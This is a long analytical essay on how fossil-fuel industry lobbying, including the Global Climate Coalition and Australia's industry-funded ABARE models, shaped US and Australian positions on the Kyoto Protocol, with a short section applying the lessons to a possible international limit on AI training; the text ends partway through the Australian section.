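# Fossil-fuel industry lobbying and national positions in climate treaty negotiations, with its lessons for limits on AI

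## How a country's position in a climate treaty is made

Climate treaties are agreements in which states promise to limit emissions of the gases that warm the atmosphere, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. Governments have negotiated them under the United Nations since the early 1990s. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first to set binding numerical limits on emissions. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Australia did not ratify it until December 2007. Coal, oil, power and manufacturing companies campaigned against binding limits in both countries, and scholars still disagree about how much that campaigning shaped the two countries' national positions. A national position is what a government offers, demands and refuses in a treaty negotiation, and whether it later ratifies the result.

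### The convention, the Berlin Mandate and Kyoto

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in New York on 9 May 1992 and opened it for signature a month later at the Rio de Janeiro summit. According to its secretariat (UNFCCC, 2000), the convention had 166 signatures by June 1993 and entered into force on 21 March 1994.

Annex I of the convention lists the developed countries, including the formerly communist states of Central and Eastern Europe. These countries undertook to adopt policies with the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. This was only an aim, with no penalty for missing it and no separate target for each country. Developing countries took on only general duties. The main reason for the split, given in the preamble of UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, was that most past and current emissions had come from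 developed countries.

Governments soon decided that this was too weak. At their first conference under the convention, which ended in Berlin on 7 April 1995, they adopted the Berlin Mandate, a decision to negotiate a protocol or another legal instrument. The text is in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its First Session* (1995). Annex I countries were to accept quantified objectives for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. Other countries were to take on no new commitments, an exemption that American opponents of the treaty later emphasized.

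A less famous clause required the objectives to take account of differences in "economic structures and resource bases", which a coal-rich country could use to argue for a lenient target. Another required the talks to begin with an analysis of possible policies. That analysis could cover the policies' economic impacts, so cost estimates had a formal place in the negotiation from the start.

The talks ended in Kyoto in December 1997. According to UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*, the protocol set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialized countries and the European Community, averaging 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Some secondary accounts misdate this period. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives its start as 2005, the year the protocol entered into force.

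Each country had its own target for its total emissions from 2008 to 2012, ranging from 8 percent below 1990 levels for the European Community to 10 percent above for Iceland. A country that emitted 100 million tons in 1990 (counting all the gases as carbon dioxide) and accepted a 5 percent cut could emit 475 million tons over the five years. If it went over, it could buy allowances from other countries. Governments set these targets without a formula. As De Pryck and colleagues note, the targets reflected what each government was willing to put forward at the time, so the national positions largely became the treaty.

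### From the ministries to ratification

A country's position starts in its ministries, often years before the final conference. The environment ministry tends to want deeper emissions cuts than the energy, industry and finance ministries do, and the foreign ministry wants an agreement it can sign. Officials try to settle the argument with a cost study, which uses a model to estimate how a proposed limit would affect income, prices or jobs. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed abatement cost, which is the cost of cutting emissions by a given amount. Companies can readily influence the process at this stage because they know their own plants and prices better than officials do.

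The president or the cabinet then approves a negotiating mandate, which sets out what the delegation may offer, what it must get in return and what it must refuse.

Governments at the conference decide by consensus, so a single determined government can hold up a text. De Pryck and colleagues point out that this power is unequal in practice. Countries with a lot at stake tend to send larger delegations, while many poor countries struggle to staff meetings that run in parallel. Companies and environmental groups attend as observers, who have no vote but can talk to delegates, including their own government's.

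A government that signs a climate treaty shows that it intends to join, but the targets bind a state only after ratification, the domestic act by which it commits itself to a treaty it has signed. Participation means joining the treaty and accepting its binding limits. A government can attend every session and sign the treaty without participating, as the United States did with Kyoto. A state can also withdraw after ratifying, as Canada did in 2011 when it was clear it would miss its target.

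The two countries that refused to ratify have quite different rules for ratification. An American president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so when all hundred vote, 34 can stop it. President Clinton did not submit the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate for a vote. The Senate had already warned against a treaty of this kind in the Byrd-Hagel resolution of July 1997. The ratification table reprinted in Certifico's *Kyoto Protocol* (2022) lists an American signature on 12 November 1998 but no ratification date.

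In Australia the cabinet decides whether to ratify a treaty. Parliament examines treaties and must pass any new law needed to carry them out, but neither house has to vote on ratification. John Howard's government signed the Kyoto Protocol on 29 April 1998, with a target that let Australia's emissions rise above their 1990 level, and later declined to ratify it. Labor won the election of November 2007, and the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, lists Australia's ratification on 12 December. An Australian lobby therefore had to persuade a small number of ministers, and it could lose all its influence over the decision when they lost office. An American lobby needed the support of 34 senators, which was enough to block ratification even if the president favored it.

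Another rule made the large emitters' decisions matter to other countries. Kyoto could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including Annex I countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of those emissions. Once it refused to ratify, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, which ratified in late 2004.

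### Why a few large losers out-organize many small winners

Most of the people whom a climate treaty would affect never lobby anyone about it. The standard explanation comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, attacked the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. When a campaign succeeds, the benefit goes to every member of the group, including those who did nothing, so each member does best by leaving the work to others. (States face the same temptation with one another. Free-riding, in a climate treaty, means enjoying the benefit of other states' restraint without sharing its cost.)

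The problem grows with the size of the group, for three reasons. First, each member gets a smaller fraction of the total benefit. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of a group of identical members, where one who acts for the group gets a tenth of the benefit if there are ten members and a millionth if there are a million. Second, one member or a few are less likely to gain enough to pay for the campaign themselves. Third, organizing costs more, since more people have to communicate, agree on shares and maintain an office.

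A hypothetical treaty would cost ten firms 100 million dollars each and bring 100 million people 20 dollars each. The losses total 1 billion dollars and the gains 2 billion, so the country as a whole would gain. Suppose also that 30 million dollars of lobbying, for or against the treaty, shifts the chance of ratification by 50 percentage points in the lobbyists' favor, and that smaller sums shift it proportionally less.

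A firm that contributes a tenth of that money, 3 million dollars, lowers the chance of ratification by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 million dollars to the firm. The contribution is therefore profitable even if the other nine firms give nothing. A citizen's equal share of a campaign for the treaty would be 30 cents, which would raise the chance of ratification by five in a billion. That increase is worth one ten-millionth of a dollar to that citizen. If all 100 million people paid, each could expect to gain 10 dollars for 30 cents, but no individual has a financial reason to pay.

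Olson called a group like these ten firms "privileged" because at least one member gains enough to act alone. If the campaign cost 200 million dollars instead, each firm's share would be 20 million, and paying it would still bring that firm only 5 million in benefit, so no firm would pay by itself. But the ten would gain 500 million together, and in so small a group each would notice if another failed to pay. Olson called this an "intermediate" group, which may or may not organize. The citizens are a "latent" group, which will organize only if members are compelled to or get something that non-payers do not, such as insurance or technical advice.

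Olson used counts by other political scientists as evidence that industries organize. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and in almost half of all trade associations a handful of members paid nearly half the cost. These figures are old, and although they show that small industries organize, they don't show that those industries get the policies they want.

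Olson argued that a few firms with a large stake have an advantage on matters peculiar to their industry, such as a tariff or a tax loophole. He did not extend this to business as a whole, which is a large, latent group and, he observed, had failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. A limit on carbon dioxide falls between these cases, because it hits a few industries very hard but is also a national question on which other organized groups take sides. Some of those groups are environmental organizations, which the theory handles poorly; Olson conceded that it was not much use for studying philanthropic bodies.

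### Bargaining at home and abroad at once

A lobby's success depends partly on how domestic pressure reaches the negotiators. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as two games that the same leader plays at once. The leader bargains with foreign governments in one game and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home in the other. A move that is sensible in one game can be ruinous in the other.

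Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where Germany agreed to extra public spending, Japan to a growth target and the United States to lift its controls on domestic oil prices. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, but it was too weak to get the policy adopted without foreign pressure. Domestic division can therefore help a treaty succeed, although it can also make one fail.

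The central idea is the "win-set", the set of agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. A treaty is possible only where the parties' win-sets overlap. Suppose country A's legislature would approve any cut in A's emissions up to 8 percent, and country B's legislature insists that A cut by at least 5 percent. Any cut from 5 to 8 percent can pass. If lobbying lowers A's ceiling to 6 percent, the talks can still succeed, and A's negotiators get a better deal because they can truthfully say that their legislature would reject a larger cut. If the ceiling falls to 4 percent, the win-sets no longer overlap and no treaty is possible.

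Putnam gave several reasons why a win-set may be small, and most of them fit the American case. When the costs of an agreement fall on a few, those few can be expected to have special influence on ratification, which is Olson's point applied to diplomacy. A two-thirds rule leaves fewer acceptable treaties than a simple majority would. In a large, self-sufficient country, most citizens lose little if the talks fail. The voting rule can be changed, at least for some subjects. After Congress refused to carry out part of an earlier trade deal, a 1974 law guaranteed future trade agreements a yes-or-no vote.

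Putnam also distinguished a government that chooses to break a promise from one that cannot keep it because ratification fails at home. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart, and a negotiator who has changed their mind has good reason to present the change as a domestic defeat. The same doubt applies to Kyoto, where a president who blames the Senate may really be constrained by it or may welcome the excuse.

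### Three explanations of the refusals

On the producer-influence view, concentrated producer interests made the American and Australian positions. Without the lobbying, cost studies and publicity that coal, oil, power and manufacturing companies paid for, both governments would have been much more likely to ratify in the years after Kyoto.

The national-cost view attributes the refusals to the high cost of cutting emissions in economies that ran on cheap fossil fuel, and to free-riding, voting rules and party politics. On this view, lobbying was secondary because it pushed governments toward a position they already had reason to take.

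According to the domestic-conflict view, a country's position depends on the balance between those at home who would gain from a treaty and those who would lose, and there are businesses on both sides. The position changes when that balance changes, for example when an election brings in a government with different supporters.

These explanations are hard to tell apart, since a country with a lot of coal will usually have both high costs and a strong coal lobby. De Pryck and colleagues cite research supporting each of the three but do not weigh them against one another. Some studies trace the American and Australian positions to fossil-fuel lobbying. Other work points to the reluctance of countries whose economies depend on fossil fuels, or concludes that conflict within the American government almost entirely explains its failure to ratify Kyoto. Weighing the explanations would require knowing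 how large the costs were, what companies did and how officials responded, and why countries with similar economies took different positions.

### What a limit on AI would be

An AI limit is an international agreement that caps, halts or sets conditions on the training of the most capable AI models. No such agreement exists. One version would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model; another would permit training above some threshold only after safety tests that other states could verify. Either would burden a small number of companies most. Some are AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Others are chipmakers: Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. The benefits, mainly a lower risk of accidents and misuse, would be spread thinly over billions of people, and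 a state that stayed outside could free-ride on the others' restraint. These stakes are distributed much as in Olson's theory, and they raise the participation problem that Kyoto faced. The climate talks are useful evidence because they have gone on for more than thirty years, long enough for researchers to compare what companies predicted and did with what governments decided. It is uncertain how well the comparison holds, partly because governments want advanced AI for their armed forces, whereas carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product.

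## The Global Climate Coalition and the United States, 1989 to 2001

The American case for the producer-influence view rests largely on the Global Climate Coalition, the first and largest group that American companies formed to oppose limits on carbon emissions. The coalition operated from 1989 until just after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The United States adopted no binding limit on its emissions during those years.

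*Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), by a sociologist at Brown University, is the fullest history of the coalition. Brulle drew on 842 press reports, the coalition's 18 appearances before Congress, its tax filings, the papers of its parent association and four interview transcripts. He is a critic who treats the coalition as part of a "countermovement" against climate action. His documents show what the coalition asked for much better than what it achieved, because many of the claims of success come from the coalition's reports to its own backers.

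### Members, money and arguments

The coalition began in June 1989 as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers, the main trade association of American industry. Sixteen organizations met monthly under the association's air quality task force. They were worried by the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to Congress in the summer of 1988, which industry considered alarmist, and by the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which had just forced chemical companies to cut their output of substances that destroy the ozone layer. Companies wanted to organize before governments imposed similar limits on carbon dioxide.

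The coalition's membership reached 43 within weeks, peaked at 79 in June 1991, and then ranged between 45 and 70 for most of the decade. In October 1991 the coalition became a separate body because only recognized nonprofit organizations could take part in the upcoming Rio conference.

Oil companies were a minority of the coalition's members. On average, electric utilities made up about 22 percent of the membership, and coal, steel and rail organizations together made up about another 22 percent. Oil and gas accounted for 15 percent, and chemicals and transportation for 12 percent each. However, the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil companies from the start. These shares also don't show who ran the coalition, because Brulle could not find out how power was distributed inside it.

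The weight of coal, power and railroads makes sense given what they stood to lose. Richard Davidson of the Union Pacific railroad told senators in June 1997 that coal brought American railroads nearly 22 percent of their revenue. His statement, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), also cited an estimate by the railroads' trade association that the treaty would cost them 1.8 to 4 billion dollars in revenue a year. The industry's estimate counted lost revenue, which is much larger than lost profit.

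Membership was cheap relative to those stakes, so Olson's free-rider problem hardly arose. In 1994, the first year with financial records, companies paid dues of $2,500 to $10,000. The coalition's income rose from a little over $400,000 that year to $1.7 million in 1997, when it spent more than $2 million. Its recorded spending through 2001 totaled $8.3 million.

The coalition's budget does not include what its members spent on their own lobbying. In *U.S. Policymakers Want Input*, the Climate Investigations Center, a research group that campaigns against the fossil-fuel industry, put political donations on behalf of coalition members at 63 million dollars between 1989 and 1999. It is hard to know how much of this was meant to influence climate policy, because large companies also donate with taxes, trade and labor law in mind.

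By September 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments, and it repeated them to Congress for years:

- Climate science was too uncertain to justify limits on emissions.
- Limits would badly damage the economy, a claim that it supported with commissioned cost studies from July 1989 on.
- Any agreement had to include developing countries.

### Rio and the voluntary plan of 1993

When negotiations on the climate convention opened in February 1991, the coalition asked for a voluntary approach built on new technology. At Rio in June 1992 it lobbied against binding cuts and handed out a video whose narrators claimed that more carbon dioxide would help feed the hungry. It also told reporters that developing countries should reduce their emissions at the same time as industrialized ones. Developing countries were certain to refuse, and Brulle concludes that the coalition made this demand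 to rule out binding cuts for anyone.

The convention contained no binding emissions cuts because the first Bush administration would not accept them. The coalition then urged the Senate to approve the convention, and the Senate did so on 7 October 1992.

The document connecting the coalition to this outcome is an activity report from the National Association of Manufacturers, which recorded the coalition's "strong and effective presence" in the talks. The report shows that the coalition was pleased, but not that any official changed position. There was at least some room for persuasion, since the government was divided. State Department staff had pressed for action under Reagan and the first Bush, and Wampler's *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* quotes a memo warning that "the costs of inaction will be too high". But nothing in Brulle's account of 1992 shows that the coalition settled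 that disagreement.

The next year is a better test, because the Clinton administration at first wanted something the coalition opposed. A policy review from about February 1993 argued for a treaty with "firm and binding" targets. The National Security Archive (2015), a nongovernmental group at George Washington University, obtained and summarized the review along with other declassified papers.

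The convention also required each country to prepare a plan of domestic measures, and the coalition wanted the American measures to be voluntary. It hired the public relations firm E. Bruce Harrison and testified to congressional committees four times in 1993. In October the administration published a plan that relied entirely on voluntary measures.

Two documents credit the coalition with this result, but neither comes from the government. In a report to the manufacturers' association, which had created it, the coalition claimed to have played "a pivotal role". Harrison's firm, in undated promotional material meant to attract clients, wrote that the coalition's work had influenced the administration's decision. The administration's retreat was also smaller than it looks, because the February review concerned a future treaty while the October plan concerned domestic policy. Three years later,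 the administration publicly supported a binding treaty.

Even so, the events of 1993 are reasonable evidence for the producer-influence view. The U.S. government favored binding limits in principle but chose the voluntary program that the coalition had demanded all year. The evidence lacks testimony from inside the government about why it made that choice.

### Defeats in Berlin and Geneva

The coalition sent 25 people to the first conference under the convention, in Berlin in April 1995, and argued against mandatory limits. Shortly before the meeting, it circulated a report it had sponsored from the forecasting company AccuWeather. The report found no increase in severe weather, and climate scientists widely dismissed it. The governments, including the American one, committed themselves to negotiating binding targets by adopting the Berlin Mandate, which the coalition regarded as a disaster.

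The coalition responded by turning to Congress. In July 1995 Harrison's firm drew up a plan to influence key members by recruiting business leaders in their districts, placing stories in local media and finding an economist to speak for the coalition's position. The economic message was to be "loss of jobs, higher energy costs, diminished competitiveness". The Berlin Mandate helped the coalition, because its exemption for developing countries gave American opponents a grievance that was easy to explain.

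The coalition's second defeat was over the science. In December 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, completed its second report. The report concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". That month the coalition also received a draft from its own scientific advisers, who, according to Brulle, found virtually all the contrarian arguments about climate science false.

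The coalition nevertheless joined an attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind that conclusion. Santer's critics alleged that he had cut references to uncertainty for political reasons and evaded peer review. They made these allegations at an IPCC presentation, in the *Washington Times* and *Energy Daily*, and in a *Wall Street Journal* article by the physicist Frederick Seitz. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, publicly defended Santer and the review process. Governments endorsed the report when they met in Geneva in July 1996, and an IPCC official later called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective".

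The coalition lost despite its access to the US government. The Climate Investigations Center counted at least ten occasions in 1996 and 1997 when the coalition's representatives met members of Congress, State Department officials, White House staff and President Clinton. The State Department asked for the coalition's views before the Geneva meeting, and the coalition sent a paper questioning Santer's integrity. At Geneva, Under Secretary of State Timothy Wirth then called for a binding target, which the coalition opposed. According to the National Security Archive's summary of a cable from the meeting, American officials complained about "industry naysayers" such as the coalition, who were lobbying the delegations of Russia and the oil-exporting countries.

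In these two years, the executive branch listened to the coalition, asked it for papers and then moved toward positions it opposed, which is a problem for any simple version of the producer-influence view. BP left the coalition in October 1996. If the coalition shaped the American position after that, it probably did so through the Senate.

### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a resolution on the climate talks on 12 June 1997. Many later accounts paraphrase it loosely. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign any climate agreement, at Kyoto or afterward, that would do either of two things:

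- set new limits for the developed countries in Annex I, unless it also bound developing countries to "specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" their own emissions over the same period; or
- result in serious harm to the American economy.

Because the first condition said "limit or reduce", a developing country could have met it by promising slower growth in its emissions while richer countries made cuts. But the Berlin Mandate ruled out any new commitments for developing countries, so a treaty that kept to the mandate could not satisfy the Senate. The second condition was vague, since it set no threshold for serious harm and did not specify who would judge it. The senators also asked that any treaty sent to them come with a detailed account of its costs and of the laws needed to carry it out.

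The Senate passed the resolution 95 to 0 on 25 July 1997, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997).

The resolution expressed an opinion, "the sense of the Senate", and had no legal force. It needed only a simple majority to pass. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Jeff Sessions told colleagues later that day that they had voted to "direct the President" not to enter such a treaty, but the president remained free to sign one and eventually did. Brulle also overstates the resolution's force by describing it as an amendment that required certain terms. The resolution mattered as a forecast of the ratification vote, because 34 senators could block a treaty and 95 had just described the one under negotiation as unacceptable.

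The coalition worked for this result. Its head, William O'Keefe, recalled weekly meetings with members of Congress, and Brulle reports that the coalition helped Byrd and Hagel gather support. On 17 July, eight days before the vote, O'Keefe testified to another Senate committee. He made all three of the coalition's standard arguments and cited the resolution's 65 sponsors with approval (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-304*). He compared sound climate policy to driving in thick fog at a speed that suits the headlights.

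The coalition's allies had already testified at two hearings that Hagel chaired in June. The witnesses included the president of the National Association of Manufacturers and an economist from Charles River Associates, a consulting firm that produced cost studies for the coalition. The railroads' association wrote to thank Byrd and Hagel for the resolution.

The resolution's wording is also close to the coalition's. The preamble warns of "significant job loss, trade disadvantages, increased energy and consumer costs", which is nearly the list in Harrison's 1995 plan. The condition on developing countries resembles the coalition's demand at Rio. The coalition's scientific argument is absent. Nothing in the resolution disputes that the climate is changing, and the preamble refers to "the need for global action". Two of the coalition's three arguments appear in the text, but that alone doesn't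 prove that the coalition put them there. Labor unions were raising the same objections about jobs and foreign competition, and a senator from a coal state could have reached them independently.

The best evidence of the coalition's influence comes from its opponents. In a draft paper of 15 July 1997, State Department officials wrote that the issue of developing countries "seems to have been created as a red herring to derail the negotiating process". They blamed industry lobbies that had "parlayed their message on developing countries into Congressional objections", along with newspaper advertisements and alarm abroad. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the officials named the coalition among the groups that had tried to delay or derail the talks from the beginning.

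These officials were writing for colleagues and had no reason to flatter the coalition, but they may have wanted to blame lobbyists because otherwise they would have had to admit that most senators disliked their proposal on its merits. The same paper contains the administration's own case for involving developing countries, so they evidently did not think the whole issue was invented.

The timing limits what the coalition's public efforts can explain. Senator Craig Thomas told the first of Hagel's hearings, on 19 June, that 61 senators had joined the resolution. The number eventually rose to 65, made up of 20 Democrats and 45 Republicans, according to ProPublica's *S.RES.98*. Thomas spoke a week after the resolution was introduced, before any industry witness had spoken at the hearings and almost a month before O'Keefe testified. If the coalition created the majority Thomas reported, it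 did so earlier, in private meetings or through the campaign Harrison had planned in members' districts. This is possible, but Brulle identifies no senator whose position the coalition changed.

The unanimous vote is also weak evidence of a blocking campaign, because senators supported the resolution for different reasons. Byrd argued that climate change was a global problem requiring global action, and hoped the vote would give American negotiators more clout. This account comes from *Vol. I, No. 4*, a newsletter of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed the treaty and had no interest in making Byrd look friendly to it. Byrd's reasoning matches Putnam's argument that a leader with a demanding legislature can extract more from foreign governments. Whether the Senate would have refused Kyoto without any lobbying is a separate question that depends on the costs and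 the two-thirds rule.

The resolution's effect on the American position is much better documented than its origins. *Kyoto Redux* (Wampler 2009) summarizes a memo of 5 September 1997 to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright about a White House meeting. Officials there had decided, largely because of Byrd-Hagel, that the existing American proposal on developing countries was inadequate. They expected other governments to reject anything stronger at Kyoto, so they planned to seek a deal among developed countries first and then open new talks on commitments for developing countries. The United States would not ratify the first agreement until the second set of talks had succeeded.

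Ten days later Clinton's advisers recommended a "much tougher line" on developing countries. They also told him that major corporations and labor unions were pressing for this and against a large energy tax.

The papers that Wampler summarizes show that caution came from within the government as well as from companies. As early as January, a Treasury official had warned colleagues that ambitious targets would have "very large economic costs". The papers also clearly show that the Senate's vote influenced the national position. The coalition's contribution to that vote is plausible but less certain.

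### The advertising campaign and the Kyoto conference

In September 1997 the coalition and several trade associations launched the Global Climate Information Project, an advertising campaign against the treaty. The Christian Science Monitor's *Global Warming Confusion* reported that the campaign cost 13 million dollars. The agency that made the advertisements was known for the "Harry and Louise" commercials against Clinton's health care plan.

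One commercial showed a man filling his gas tank while a narrator warned that gasoline could rise by 50 cents a gallon and that China, India and Mexico were exempt. In another, a hand cut up a map of the world until the United States was nearly alone. Both ended with the line "It's not global and it won't work". The Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads* contains the scripts and a list of 35 sponsors, including the coalition, the American Petroleum Institute, the Edison Electric Institute (representing power companies), the Chamber of Commerce, farm groups and the United Mine Workers.

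The campaign cost 13 million dollars, more than the coalition's entire recorded spending from 1994 to 2001. The coalition spent only about 2 million dollars in 1997, so most of the campaign's money must have come from other organizations. The coalition's budget is therefore a poor measure of how much industry was willing to pay.

The campaign also began more than a month after the Byrd-Hagel vote, so it can't have caused the result. Inside Climate News' *GCC's 1997 Newspaper Ad Opposing the Kyoto Protocol* (2018) shows, however, that the coalition had already placed its own advertisement in the *New York Times* in June. O'Keefe considered the campaign very successful at turning the public against the treaty, but Brulle offers no polling to support this, and O'Keefe's own coalition had helped to run the campaign.

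At Kyoto in December the coalition lobbied against the protocol and lost again. The United States agreed to cut its emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level. Developing countries took on no new limits, so the protocol failed the Senate's first condition, even though several senators had gone to Kyoto with the American delegation. Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, names Hagel, John Kerry and four others.

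The administration conceded on ratification instead. On the day governments adopted the protocol, Vice President Al Gore announced that the president would not submit it to the Senate without "meaningful participation by key developing nations". Officials had planned something close to this in September in response to Byrd-Hagel. The coalition failed to stop the United States from agreeing to the protocol, but the Senate resolution it had promoted became the administration's stated reason for not seeking ratification.

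### Signature without ratification

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November 1998, according to the United Nations' official treaty record, not in December 1997, as Brulle states. Governments adopted the text on 11 December 1997, but it did not open for signature until 16 March 1998. Lipscomb's *Memos regarding "Signing Kyoto Protocol" and "Climate Change COP-6 Negotiations Issues"* reviews a February 1998 memo in which White House staff were still advising Clinton on when to sign.

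Neither the Byrd-Hagel vote nor the advertising campaign prevented Clinton's government from signing the Kyoto Protocol, which matters for judging the coalition's influence. The government signed almost sixteen months after the vote and a year after the campaign, when it knew how strong the opposition was.

After Kyoto, the coalition and the Global Climate Information Project tried to raise money for another campaign, but their members declined to pay because most thought that Byrd-Hagel and a Republican Senate were enough protection. "The appetite just wasn't there for it", a coalition official told an interviewer. Brulle finds no evidence of a significant public campaign in 1998. The episode fits the view that lobbying had become secondary by then, but it does not show how much lobbying in earlier years had contributed to the Senate's opposition.

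The coalition put its remaining effort into stopping the administration from carrying out the treaty through ordinary regulation. In July 1998 it circulated *Quotes About the Kyoto Protocol* (1998), a sheet of statements by House Democrats who opposed implementing the protocol before the Senate had ratified it. In another paper from that year, the coalition accused the administration of acting "through the back door" and said that, by its own count, at least 31 state legislatures were moving to block the protocol at state level. ClimateFiles, the Climate Investigations Center's online archive, describes that paper in *1998 GCC "Environmental Showdown"*.

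At a conference in Buenos Aires in November 1998, the administration tried to bring developing countries into an emissions trading system, which might have satisfied the Senate's first condition. The attempt failed. By then the Lewinsky scandal had also weakened Clinton, and he never sent the protocol to the Senate.

### Bush's rejection and the talking points of 2001

In March 2001 the new president, George W. Bush, rejected the Kyoto Protocol, ending any prospect that the government would seek ratification. The United States had never ratified the protocol and so was not a party to it, although Brulle and many others describe Bush's decision as a formal withdrawal.

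By this time, shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action had pushed most of the major oil and car companies to leave the coalition. In March 2000 it had reorganized to include only trade associations.

The best-known evidence about the coalition dates from this last period. On 21 June 2001 Paula Dobriansky, the under secretary of state who led American climate negotiations, was due to meet the coalition. (Brulle describes this as a meeting with White House staff, although the briefing came from the State Department.) Ken Brill, an acting assistant secretary, prepared talking points for her. One of them, quoted in ClimateFiles' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting*, reads, "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you."

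This is stronger evidence than anything the coalition wrote about itself, because a senior official in the government that made the decision credited the coalition with a share in it, in an internal paper. But Brill was drafting remarks for Dobriansky to make to the coalition three months after the decision, and officials preparing to meet an interest group have a strong incentive to tell it that its views counted. The sentence contains no detail about what the input was, who received it or whether Bush would have decided differently without it, and "in part" could mean almost any degree of influence. A record from before March 2001 showing that the coalition's arguments reached Bush or changed an adviser's recommendation would be far better evidence, but Brulle does not cite one.

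The coalition was one of several groups with access to the new administration. Dobriansky's meeting was part of a series that summer, and ClimateFiles' *2001 State Department Briefing for Don Pearlman, Climate Council Meeting* describes another, on 9 July, with a lawyer who ran a rival industry lobby and advised Saudi Arabia in the negotiations. Coal producers and coal-burning companies had given more than 250,000 dollars to Bush's campaign, according to the Center for Public Integrity. When Bush also abandoned a plan to restrict carbon dioxide at home, an official of the Competitive Enterprise Institute told supporters that persuading him had been a "famous victory". Because so many groups pushed in the same direction and claimed the results, the evidence supports the producer-influence view better as a claim about the fossil-fuel and power industries together than as a claim about the coalition.

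Brill's talking points also included a less noticed question for Dobriansky to ask the coalition: "what type of international alternatives to Kyoto would you support?" The talks were to resume the following month, and the American government had rejected the existing treaty without settling on a replacement. Officials were therefore inviting an industry lobby to help define the next American position, which is evidence of access even if the compliment was only politeness. The coalition had little time to use that access, because it stopped operating that summer. It announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded.

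## Coal, aluminium and Australia's position on Kyoto

Companies lobbied the government in Australia, as they did in Washington, but they also helped pay for an economic model that the Australian government used in the climate negotiations. The model belonged to the Australian Bureau of Agricultural and Resource Economics (ABARE), a research bureau inside the Department of Primary Industries and Energy. ABARE provides the best Australian evidence for the producer-influence view, because an official investigator examined its funding in 1997 and journalists have since obtained many of its internal papers.

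Australia mined coal for export and burned it for most of its electricity. Some of that electricity went to aluminium smelters, which use so much power that a carbon charge could determine whether a new one opened in Australia or Asia.

### Fifty thousand dollars for a seat

The government created ABARE in 1988 by merging two older bureaus, and Brian Fisher, an agricultural economist, ran it for most of the next two decades. ABARE had long earned some outside income, but in 1993 the government told it to raise 30 percent of its funding externally by 1995–96, and later increased the target to 40 percent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, gave these figures in *Report of the investigation into ABARE's External Funding* (1998). Payments from other government agencies counted towards the target, though some later accounts describe it as a target for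 private money.

In March 1993, ABARE began work on MEGABARE, a model for estimating what emission limits would cost. It was a general equilibrium model, meaning one in which all markets adjust together after a policy change. Fisher himself decided to build it, without an instruction from a minister. ABARE first hoped that industry would pay half the cost of the model, then settled on a third each from industry, other agencies and itself.

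A private consultant helped raise the money through the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies. In a November 1993 fax, the consultant asked how much "membership/influence" on the model's steering committee would depend on the size of a sponsor's payment.

The Australian Coal Association paid 100,000 Australian dollars over two years and the Business Council 60,000, together about a quarter of the model's cost. Three government bodies paid another 127,000. For the next model, GIGABARE, ABARE set a fixed fee of 50,000 dollars a year for a seat on the steering committee. Ten organizations paid it in 1996–97:

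- the Australian Aluminium Council, the Business Council and the Electricity Supply Association;
- the mining companies BHP and CRA (later Rio Tinto);
- the oil companies Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Norway's Statoil; and
- the federal environment department.

Together they covered half of that year's costs.

In May 1997 the Australian Conservation Foundation, a large environmental group, applied for a seat and asked ABARE to waive the fee. Fisher replied that the foundation's expertise would be valuable but that he could not waive the fee. He gave no reason. ABARE later told the Ombudsman that a free seat could have encouraged "free rider behaviour", because other applicants would have wanted the same terms and existing members might have refused to pay for the second year.

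Companies with a lot to lose could justify the fee but the foundation could not, which is a small example of the collective action problem Olson described. The environment department had warned ABARE about this in November 1996 and told it that critics were calling the first model a "captive of industry".

### What the Ombudsman found

The foundation complained to the Ombudsman, Philippa Smith, who reported in February 1998. She concluded that ABARE had set up the committees mainly to raise money and that calling them steering committees was misleading. A normal public service steering committee has a balanced membership and does not charge for entry. ABARE conceded that "sponsor committee" would have been more accurate. She also found that the fees were "exclusionary in their effect" on groups with limited resources.

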